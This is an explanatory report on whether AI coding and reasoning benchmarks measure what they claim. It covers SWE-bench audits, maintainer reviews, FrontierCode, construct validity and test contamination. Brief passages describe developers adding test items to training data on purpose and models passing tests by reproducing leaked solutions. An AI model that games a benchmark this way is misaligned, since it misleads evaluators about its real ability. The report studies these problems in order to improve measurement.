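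A test written for one fix can reject another that works just as well. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user reported in an issue that a function ignored one of its settings. The developers decided to retire the setting, and the test checks for the exact wording of the warning they added. The issue does not mention a warning, so a model could pass only by guessing the wording or remembering it.

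To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of them, with three reviewers per task. It discarded the 68.3% in which at least one reviewer found a serious problem and chose 500 of the rest for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. The new selection was somewhat easier, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as one would expect if many of the discarded tasks had been unfair.

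A model's score on this kind of benchmark depends heavily on the additional software it needs to search and edit files. On a smaller version of SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved from 2.7% to 28.3% of the tasks with different software.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. That month, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives faulty tests and leaked answers as the reasons.

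OpenAI had engineers audit 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. For example, one set of tests used a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the issue, so working solutions without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description left out. One task was based on a pull request that fixed three problems in a mathematics library, and its tests covered all three even though the description included only one.

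OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and 59.4% of the audited tasks is about 82, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If all 82 were impossible to solve fairly and the rest were sound, a perfect model would score about 84%. The best models were already close to that, so a further gain of a point or two was very weak evidence of greater skill.

The first evidence of leakage came from GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a setting that was not requested in the issue but appeared in the software's later release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task. All three reproduced the original fix or exact task details for at least some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only the task's ID. OpenAI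 published examples rather than a count, so the audit proves leakage but doesn't show how much it raised any model's score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, a similar benchmark with longer tasks. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and later in 2026 it withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The share could be higher, because neither group examined the tasks that the filter had not flagged.

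Tests in some of the broken tasks were too lenient and passed incomplete fixes. The engineers found this fault more often than the agents did. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, through lenient tests, lucky guesses or leaked solutions. Broken tasks can therefore make a benchmark overstate a model's ability as well as understate it.

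### What maintainers accepted

In March 2026, METR published a study in which four maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written changes. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. The changes covered 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks and came from GPT-5 and four versions of Anthropic's Claude, released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

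METR asked the maintainers to decide whether to accept each change as they would in their own projects. It did not tell them whether a person or a model had written the change, though they may sometimes have guessed. They could not run their projects' usual automatic checks, and METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions. METR therefore included 47 of the original human-written changes, all of which the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR treats this as the highest rate anyone could expect and divides each model's acceptance rate by it, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

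Acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below test scores with the adjustment and 35 points below without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks, while maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the changes that pass the tests, even allowing for noise.

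The existence of the gap is much better established than its size. The study used only 47 human-written changes, so the true acceptance rate for human work could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. That uncertainty alone would put the gap between about 16 and 29 points, and METR's margin of error leaves it out. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where a single maintainer made every decision.

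METR also counted every change that failed the tests as one maintainers would reject. In a check of 27 issues, it found only one where an acceptable change had failed the tests. OpenAI's audit suggests that unfair tests were more common than that, at least among the hard tasks, so METR may have somewhat underestimated the models' acceptance rates.

Some of the rejected changes worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke other code or did not fix the issue at all, despite passing the tests. The mix of failures depended on the model. Claude Opus 4 had only slightly more changes accepted than its predecessor, but many more of its failures were only matters of code quality. GPT-5 did much worse on quality than the Claude models. These differences matter to a team choosing a model, because an editor can tidy up clumsy code in minutes, while a hidden bug may reach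 users.

METR also used the results to estimate the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes when the code was judged by the tests, but about eight minutes when it was judged by the maintainers. These estimates are rough because few of the benchmark's tasks take longer than an hour. Still, forecasts of how much work AI can take over could be wrong by a much larger factor than a 24-point gap suggests if they are based on test scores.

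METR stresses that the study does not show that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise after reading the maintainer's comments. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the style problems. The gap therefore measures how much a reader would overestimate a model by taking a score of 60% to mean that it resolves 60% of issues unaided. A developer who gives feedback might get acceptable code from the same model much more often.

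It is also unclear from METR's data how fast merge rates are improving. METR estimates that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference is not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR left out models that were not the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn alone, the trend was reversed. The trend also depends on the starting point, because acceptance rose a lot between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then hardly at all with Claude Opus 4. Five models are too few to tell a slower trend from chance, and all five are now outdated.

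### Writing the maintainers' standards into the test

Asking maintainers to review every new model's code would be slow and expensive, so the coding company Cognition asked them to write down requirements that software could check. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version of the resulting benchmark, released in June. It has 150 tasks from 36 projects, and the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task. The instructions are deliberately short because human contributors also have to work out many of a project's requirements from its existing code.

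Each task has a list of weighted criteria. Some are blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it, and a solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. A change that fixes the bug but rewrites unrelated files can score zero, while one with slightly awkward code loses only a few points.

FrontierCode checks behaviour with ordinary tests and also checks the tests that the model writes. It runs the model's tests on the original faulty code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there would not have caught the bug. Another check limits which files a change may touch and how many lines it may add. For some tasks, a language model adapts the benchmark's tests to the names used in the solution, which should prevent failures like those over get_annotation. A language model also judges qualities such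 as readability.

One task is to write a single function that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user sees the same text, so a test of behaviour would pass. But if a developer later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer had decided that this fault would block the code from being accepted.

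Each task's author looked for gaps in the criteria by trying to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution, then writing an unusual but valid one to see whether the criteria unfairly rejected it. Lu and colleagues report an 81% improvement over SWE-Bench Pro, but describe it in one place as fewer false positives (bad solutions that pass) and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives (valid solutions that fail).

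The current version, described in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), came out in October. It draws on 55% more projects, and its tasks require larger changes and include 43% more blockers. More of the criteria test thoroughness, such as whether a model told about a bug in one place also fixes it in similar code. Claude Opus 5.5 led the first results with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8% and Grok 4.7 with 28.6%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). These scores are not merge rates, because a solution can clear every blocker and still lose points. The share of solutions that pass is therefore at least as high as the score, and probably higher.

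On the 50 hardest tasks in the first version of FrontierCode, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4%, and The Decoder reports 29.3% for the newer Claude Fable 5. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same two models scored 69.2% and 80.3%. Models released in 2026 have therefore improved quickly at meeting maintainers' written standards as well as at passing tests. The difference between Fable 5's scores on the two benchmarks does not measure the effect of stricter grading, because the tasks differ too. METR's comparison isolates that effect better, because maintainers reviewed the same changes that the tests were run on.

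Maintainers set FrontierCode's standards, but it is still an intrinsic evaluation because software and language models apply those standards, and no maintainer has to look after the code afterwards. A good test of FrontierCode's criterion validity would be to repeat METR's blind review with changes that pass FrontierCode and see how many the maintainers accept.

Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a coding agent, Devin, and trains its own models. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised the new model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1 at a much lower price. In Cognition's later comparison of eight models, SWE-2 ranked third on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0, with 23.9%. This drop suggests that Cognition didn't choose the new version to flatter its own model, but it might also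 mean that SWE-2's training suited the older tasks unusually well.

Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent leakage, so outsiders cannot inspect them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page labels that version "Not enough info". Artificial Analysis, a testing company, now runs its own implementation of version 2.0, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each (*AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*). This independently checks the models' scores, but not whether the criteria match what maintainers would decide.

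### Evidence from developers at work

A change that a maintainer would accept can still take up more of a developer's time than it saves. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly more than 200 programmers worked on coding tasks in an online editor, with help from one of several models through autocomplete or chat. The models are long obsolete, but the study is still a useful comparison of benchmark scores with time saved.

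Programmers were more productive with models that had higher benchmark scores, so the benchmarks had some criterion validity. But the gains in productivity were not proportional to the gaps in scores. *ChatBench* found something similar with exam questions, where the stronger model's lead shrank when people used the models. Programmers also did not reliably prefer the help that made them faster.

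That finding matters for *Copilot Arena* (2025), in which Chi, Chen and colleagues collected preferences from programmers doing their own work. Their free add-on for a popular code editor showed two suggested completions from different models and recorded which one the programmer accepted. It gathered more than 11,000 choices among ten models. The ranking differed from those of static benchmarks, partly because the programmers' code and tasks differed from typical test questions. Preferences varied little by programming language but considerably by type of task.

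*Copilot Arena* has more realistic tasks than a benchmark because they come from programmers' own work. But programmers choose between two completions within moments, before finding out whether the code works. The ranking therefore reflects which suggestions look most useful, and *The RealHumanEval* gives a reason to doubt that those suggestions also save the most time.

Records of merged code avoid that problem, since they include only changes a project accepted. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 pull requests merged between April 2025 and June 2026 into the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three language models read each one and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the same change without AI. Epoch took the middle estimate and divided the hours among the days the contributors worked on the change.

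Among 41 core contributors, 8.2% of working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced changes that would take at least 24 hours of unassisted work. The share in the same quarter of 2025 was 2.0%, but that was only two of 101 days. The second half of 2025 is a better baseline because it covers 1,000 days, about 1% of which reached that level. The increase is too large to be noise from small samples, and no engineer can do 24 hours of work in a day unaided.

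The figures still don't show how much time AI saved. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a feature in one eight-hour day that would have taken 30 hours by hand. If the engineer would otherwise have skipped the feature and spent the day on something else, the company has not saved 22 hours. It has gained the difference in value between the feature and the other work. Epoch therefore describes its estimates as an upper limit on time saved.

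The estimates are also uncertain. On the typical pull request, the highest of the three was 2.5 times the lowest. If the models overestimated every change by the same factor, the upward trend would still be real, although fewer days would reach 24 hours. An error that grew over time would be a bigger problem. METR's maintainers complained that some AI-written code was verbose, and estimates based on length rather than difficulty would be too high for such code. Epoch told the models to judge difficulty rather than length, but had no record of actual working times to check the estimates against. It also inferred working days from the dates when contributors saved their code, so several days' work saved on one date would look like one unusually productive day.

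The records have no comparison group, so even perfect estimates could not separate the effect of AI from that of any changes in the Codex team's staff or plans over those 15 months. METR avoided this problem in its trials of developer speed by randomly assigning the use of AI.

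## Does a score measure what its name says?

Maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, so "resolved" was too strong a word for many of the issues the benchmark counted that way. The same doubt applies to any score with a broad name. A "reasoning" score comes from particular questions in a particular format, but people treat it as evidence of a much wider ability.

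### Kinds of validity

Psychologists faced this problem first, because they cannot observe a trait such as anxiety directly and compare it with a test score. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the modern idea of construct validity in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They proposed working out what else should be true if a test measures the trait, then checking whether it is. For example, if a questionnaire measures anxiety, students' scores should rise before an exam and fall after it.

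Researchers now distinguish several kinds of evidence about whether a score measures what its name says. Suppose a company releases 500 logic puzzles in English, each with one right answer, and calls them a test of reasoning.

A test has face validity if it looks like a measure of the construct. Logic puzzles look like a measure of reasoning, but this is weak evidence that they measure it. A model may have memorised the answers or picked up clues in the wording, and someone reading the puzzles would not notice.

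A test has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the construct. The puzzles require deduction, but the word "reasoning" also covers planning, finding causes and weighing uncertain evidence. A high score is therefore good evidence of skill at deductive puzzles but much weaker evidence of skill at reasoning in general.

Convergent validity is whether the scores agree with other tests of the same construct, so models that do well on the puzzles should also do well on other reasoning tests. Discriminant validity is whether the scores agree less with tests of something else. If puzzle scores agree just as closely with scores on a history quiz, the puzzles may be measuring how good a model is overall. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named both checks in 1959.

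The puzzle scores have criterion validity if they predict a separate outcome, such as how often engineers using the model find the cause of a fault. A test can pass this check without measuring what it is named for. If some models are better than others at everything, the history quiz might predict fault-finding as well as the puzzles do. A sound test of reasoning can also fail to predict the outcome because the job depends on something else, such as whether users give the model the information it needs, as the trial of medical advice showed.

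### What benchmark papers report

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed how often benchmark makers provide such evidence. (Andrew Bean also led the medical-advice trial.) They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" left 2,189. GPT-4o mini screened out papers that did not introduce a suitable benchmark, leaving 522. Twenty-nine specialists read these and kept 445.

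One specialist answered a fixed list of questions about each paper: what it set out to measure, how it chose and scored its tasks, and what it concluded.

| Practice | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| Defines what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| Gives evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compares the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Compares models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
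| Uses uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

A definition did not always settle what a benchmark measured. The reviewers judged 47.8% of the definitions to be contested, such as those of "harmlessness", so only about 41% of the papers had a definition that most researchers would accept. The lack of statistics is easier to fix but just as serious, because a lead of a point or two on a small benchmark is often due to chance.

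The choice of items was another common weakness. Easily obtained datasets made up the whole benchmark in 12.3% of the papers and part of it in another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score would therefore not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

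The review makes eight recommendations. Benchmark makers should define what they are measuring, keep other skills from affecting the score, choose representative items, and explain the limits of any data they reuse. They should also prepare for test leakage, compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and argue explicitly for the benchmark's validity.

Bean and colleagues apply these recommendations to GSM8K, a widely used set of primary-school arithmetic word problems. Solving the problems requires reading comprehension and accurate calculation as well as reasoning. GSM8K's makers gave their own model a calculator, but other developers might not, so scores could differ between models that reason equally well. Bean and colleagues suggest accepting an expression such as 3 × 12 + 5 as the answer and having the marking program calculate the result. They consider GSM8K a generally valid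 test of primary-school mathematics, but less clearly a test of logical reasoning.

The review's percentages are approximate. When a second specialist coded 46 of the papers, agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.52). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, including several of the most closely watched in 2026. The reviewers recorded what papers reported, so a benchmark whose makers never argued for its validity may still be a good one.

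### Do many scenarios mean many abilities?

HELM has 42 scenarios and BIG-bench 204 tasks, but a model's results on them may depend on far fewer abilities. Psychologists study the same question about human tests with the latent factor model, which Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applies to language models. Its equation is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on p tests, and f is its level on each of k hidden abilities, called factors, with k smaller than p. L is a table of loadings, which express how strongly each test depends on each factor. The last term, e, is whatever is peculiar to a single test, such as a confusing instruction, plus random error. Written out for test i, the equation is:

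xᵢ = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + Lᵢₖfₖ + eᵢ

Researchers observe only the scores. They estimate the loadings by finding the values that best reproduce the correlations between tests across many models.

Suppose two mathematics tests have loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 on one factor, and a history quiz has a loading of 0.1. If the scores are standardized and nothing else connects the tests, the correlation between any two is the product of their loadings. The mathematics tests then correlate at 0.56, which is convergent validity, and the first of them correlates with the history quiz at only 0.08, which is discriminant validity. If the quiz also had a loading of 0.7, there would be no reason to call the factor mathematical.

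Kearns used the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. The average correlation between two tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up attributes in a list had a correlation of 0.93, and a task about sports had a correlation of 0.11 with one about working out who is lying. In the ordinary factor model, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and the next explained 16%.

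He suspected that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for the size of the model. People have no equivalent of a parameter count, but larger language models tend to do better at almost everything. He therefore made each ability depend partly on n, the number of parameters:

f = w log n + ε

The vector w gives the effect of size on each ability, and ε is the part of the ability that size does not explain. Kearns also replaced each score with a multiple of log[(score − c) / (1 − score)] plus a constant, where c is the score from guessing. This accounts for progress being harder near the top. On a test with four options, a rise from 90% to 95% counts nearly three times as much as a rise from 60% to 65%.

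With both changes, three factors explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on simple counting and parsing, the second on tasks such as spotting sarcasm, and the third on keeping track of several steps. Kearns concludes that the apparent single general ability was an effect of model size.

His own results give reasons to doubt this. Transforming the scores without adding size produced almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the transformation, rather than the size term, broke up the dominant factor. Removing the effect of size from the scores lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48, so something else, perhaps the quality of their training, must also make some models better across tasks. Factor analysis can often redescribe one general ability as several correlated ones without fitting the data any worse, so the number of large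 factors depends partly on which description the analyst chooses.

Kearns also tested whether his factors could predict scores on a task left out of the analysis. The average squared error on the highest scores was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for model size alone. The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant, and about 70% of it came from a single task. Many of the 4,395 models may also be closely related. Ilić and Gignac had cut an earlier version of the leaderboard from 3,862 models to 591, partly to remove redundant ones.

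### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

If a few factors explain most scores, researchers should be able to run some benchmarks and predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, tried this with public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible combinations had a score. Their program, BenchPress, fills the gaps with this formula, after putting the scores on a common scale:

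predicted score = overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂

The offsets account for models that are generally strong and benchmarks that are generally easy. The numbers a₁ and a₂ describe the model, and b₁ and b₂ describe the benchmark. If the model has a strength that helps on the benchmark, the corresponding product is positive and raises the prediction.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's scores and predicted them with a median error of 4.6 points. They then looked for a small set of benchmarks that could predict the rest. The best five, which included tests of scientific knowledge, competitive programming and abstract puzzles, gave a median error of 3.9 points. For 27 models newer than any in the data used for prediction, five known scores gave a median error of 4.8 points. The 3.9 and 4.8 figures are somewhat too low because they include the known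 scores as perfect predictions. The 3.9 is also optimistic because the researchers chose the five benchmarks using the same data on which they measured the error.

The researchers describe the scores as largely determined by two numbers per model, and two factors did give the most accurate predictions. This does not prove that models have only two abilities, because more than three-quarters of the scores are missing. A method with more factors would have little data to estimate them and could predict worse even if the factors were real. The researchers also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variation in blocks of data with no gaps, but these blocks are small. One has 13 benchmarks but only six models, so five factors at most would explain all of its variation.

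One experiment is evidence against the benchmarks' discriminant validity. For each of 43 benchmarks, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid all the others on the same topic, so that the program had to predict a mathematics score, for instance, without any other mathematics scores. The predictions got no detectably worse. A high score on a mathematics benchmark is therefore a good indication of a model's general strength, and on this evidence the benchmark's topic adds surprisingly little information. The topic does add some, because the second factor separated coding and long documents from competition mathematics and web research.

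A high correlation between two benchmarks does not show that they measure the same ability. Among children aged four to twelve, height and vocabulary rise together because both increase with age, but teaching a child new words does not make the child taller. Similarly, benchmark scores in mathematics, coding and knowledge tend to rise together because AI companies usually improve all three in the same new model. If a company trained a model on code alone, its coding score could rise while its other scores stayed the same, and predictions of those scores based on the correlation in past models would be wrong.

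Predictions are also least reliable for models with similar scores, where a benchmark is most informative. BenchPress put pairs of models in the right order 92.1% of the time when their scores differed by at least five points, but only 83.8% of the time across all pairs with different scores. Leading models are often within a point or two of one another. A median error doesn't show how large the worst misses are, and the researchers chose the median partly because a few misses were very large. In HELM's first round, the most accurate model did far worse than some weaker ones at sorting research papers, which a prediction from its other scores would almost certainly have missed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a predictable score does not make a benchmark unnecessary, because running it can show where a model fails and whether the test was in its training data.

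### The format is part of the test

Changing the layout of a question can change a model's score more than switching to a different model would. For HELM in 2022, Liang and colleagues tested OPT, Meta's 175-billion-parameter model, in two ways on HellaSwag, the test about continuing everyday situations. OPT scored 79.1%, among the best results, when they presented each of the four endings separately and took as its answer the one to which it assigned the highest probability. It scored 30.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, when they listed all four endings in one prompt, as in an exam, after five solved examples.

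Both numbers measure accuracy on the same questions, and both could appear in a table under "common sense". The exam layout also requires the model to match each ending to a letter, which many models of that time did badly. A reader who saw only the 30.2% would conclude that OPT lacked common sense, when it mostly had trouble with multiple choice. Newer models do much better with exam layouts, but the layout can still change results a lot.

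A 2026 dispute over ChatGPT Health shows how this can affect a safety claim. The structured test described earlier found that the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, meaning that it recommended care that was not urgent enough. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced this figure to 33 of 64 answers, which came from 16 variations of four cases, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. The instructions required the chatbot to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

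Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the test's 60 cases, without the variations, to six other models in four formats. A doctor checked the versions they had rewritten in a patient's words.

| Patient's message | Form of answer | Under-triage in the four emergencies | Acceptable answers, all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the test's instructions | Letter with explanation | 16.7% | 81.8% |
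| Original, without the instructions | Free text | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

Overall accuracy changed by less than six points, but under-triage in the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage fell into the category "see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours". In the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The scale has no category for same-day care, so the two language models judging the answers had to choose between an emergency and a wait of one or two days.

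The comparison does not clear ChatGPT Health, which the researchers could not test because it was not available in their region. They also used only the basic version of each case, on which ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one emergency out of four, so 17% and 51.6% are not directly comparable. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so some may have given worse advice in free text, rather than the same advice that a judge scored differently. The models mostly under-triaged the asthma case without measurements in all four formats, although the doctor who audited the answers did not agree that it had to be an emergency.

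Fraile Navarro and colleagues also reported, in an earlier version of their paper, that natural conversation improved the models' performance. They based this on 17 of their own cases, on which accuracy was 6.4 points higher with patient-style messages. They withdrew the general claim after free-text answers to such messages scored 3.1 points lower than the original format on the original test's cases. Neither team's results support a single under-triage rate for health chatbots. Neither team tested the most realistic format, a conversation in which the patient replies, although 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

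### Drawing the questions from real jobs

Benchmark makers can improve content validity by starting from the work people do. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's attempt to do this for office work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of American GDP. From the occupations in each sector whose tasks are mostly digital, they chose those with the highest total pay, 44 in all, including lawyers, nurses and software developers.

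People with an average of 14 years' experience in these occupations then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. The average task would take an expert seven hours. For 220 of the tasks, other experts compared the model's product with a human expert's without being told which was which. The best model in 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons, a figure now mainly of historical interest.

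GDPval covers paid work far better than exam questions do, but it covers only part of each job. It leaves out tasks that involve extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people. Its prompts also contain all the necessary context, whereas people at work often have to find out what the client wants. Models did worse when some of that context was removed. A win rate of 47.6% therefore does not mean that a model could do nearly half of a lawyer's job.

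Two expert graders agreed on only 71% of comparisons, which a single win rate does not show. Prompting GPT-5 to check its work and layout raised its win rate by five points, partly because this removed stray black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDF files. It is reasonable to count such faults because clients care about them, but the score then reflects both professional skill and tidy formatting.

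Not everyone agrees that a benchmark's content should mirror the economy. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) argues that AI revenue will be concentrated in a few fields where the most capable models are worth their price. The benchmark covers 11 such fields, including chip design, biology and law, and deliberately omits government, real estate and insurance. When it was released in November 2026, the best model scored 12%. A follow-up the same month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026), criticizes GDPval and other benchmarks for choosing fields by share of GDP.

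GDPval and GDPx can serve different purposes, so a difference in their tasks isn't necessarily a mistake. An economist who wants to know how much ordinary office work models can do needs the breadth of GDPval, while an investor tracking the most advanced uses might prefer GDPx. The makers of both could truthfully call their score a measure of economically valuable work, so readers need to know how they chose the tasks.

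OpenAI has since reported, in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), that larger gains on GDPval went with faster growth in business use of its most advanced models. Across 19 types of department, the correlation between GPT-5.6's improvement on GDPval and the growth in usage was 0.34, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026).

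This is weak evidence of criterion validity. A correlation of 0.34 means that benchmark gains account for about 12% of the variance in usage growth, and with only 19 departments the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. Usage is also a doubtful criterion, because people may use a model more because it is useful, because their employer encourages it or because it needs several attempts at a task. Time saved or errors avoided would be better criteria.

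### Outcome measures have names too

Workflow studies have the same problems, because their outcome measures also stand for something broader. In the first Nairobi study, some of the drop in "treatment errors" may reflect better note-taking rather than better treatment. Researchers can question whether a score measures "productivity" or "quality of care", just as they can with "reasoning".

Many companies use handling time to measure a support team's efficiency. It has good face validity, since an agent who needs fewer minutes per contact can deal with more customers. Its content validity is poorer because it leaves out whether the customer's problem was solved. For convergent validity, it should improve along with other signs of efficiency, such as the number of problems solved per shift. For discriminant validity, it should not improve merely because agents give shorter answers or customers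 bring easier problems. For criterion validity, a company might compare handling time with its total cost of solving a problem.

Suppose that a company introduces an assistant and average handling time falls from 10.0 minutes to 9.5, a reduction of 5%. At the same time, the share of customers who have to come back about the same problem rises from 10% to 14%. If a repeat contact takes as long as a first one and nobody comes back twice, the staff time per issue is:

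minutes per issue = handling time × (1 + share of repeat contacts)

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling time per contact | 10.0 min | 9.5 min | −5% |
| Repeat contacts | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| Minutes per issue | 11.0 | 10.83 | about −1.5% |

More than two-thirds of the apparent saving disappears, although every number in the first row is correct. A randomized trial would not fix this, because it could show that the assistant caused the fall in handling time but not that handling time was the right thing to measure.

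The remaining 1.5% depends on the assumption about repeat contacts. These may take longer than first contacts, because the customer may be annoyed and the agent has to read what happened the first time. If first contacts take 10.0 minutes before the assistant and 9.5 with it, and repeat contacts take 15 minutes throughout, the time per issue rises from 11.5 minutes to 11.6. With those first-contact times, the assistant saves the company time only if repeat contacts take less than 12.5 minutes. Minutes per issue also leaves out the customers' own time, and 40 more of every 1,000 customers now have to contact the company again.

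## What does test leakage do to each kind of evidence?

Even a well-designed benchmark stops measuring ability if the model has already seen the answers, and the model's score is usually too high as a result. Leakage is less of a problem for workflow studies, because new work brings new cases. But people in the control group of these studies may use the tool being tested, which usually makes it look less useful than it is. Trial researchers call this contamination, a term also used for test leakage.

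### How test items reach training data

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four common ways that test items get into training data. Companies train models on web text, which may include a benchmark's own files. It may also include blog posts, teaching materials and worked solutions based on the questions. The sample requests and answers that companies use for further training can contain benchmark-like questions too. Finally, some developers add test items on purpose to raise their scores.

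A developer can also tune a model towards a known test by training it on other questions of the same kind, without copying any of the test itself. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) counts this as a level of contamination, alongside exact copies and rewordings. This definition is broad, since some benchmarks include training questions for this purpose.

Test questions can also leak through synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. If a company has a model rewrite web pages as tutorials and exercises, the model can turn one page containing a test question into many rewordings of that question.

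The developers of Olmo 3 published its training data, which most companies don't do. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a 1% sample of the data from the first training stage and all the data from later stages for semantic duplicates. These are training items that differ in wording from a test item but teach a model enough to solve it. The researchers found at least one for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a test of competitive programming, and for every problem in MBPP, a test of basic Python.

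Many of these matches were probably not copied from the benchmarks. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain several such functions. But the researchers also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark on which the Olmo team had reported results. The team has since corrected the error.

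### How a leak changes a score

Suppose that a model can really solve 60% of a benchmark's questions. A fifth of the questions were in its training data, and it gets 95% of those right. Its score is:

0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

The model now appears to beat a rival that scored 64% without any leaked questions, although the rival is four points better.

More generally, if a model's true accuracy is a, its accuracy on leaked questions is m, and a share s of the questions has leaked, the leak raises the model's score by s × (m − a). The same leak therefore helps weak models more than strong ones. It adds seven points for the model above, but would add only one for a model with a true accuracy of 90%. If the rival had trained on the same fifth of the questions, it would have scored 70.2%, so both scores would be too high but the models would be ranked correctly.

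### Measured effects

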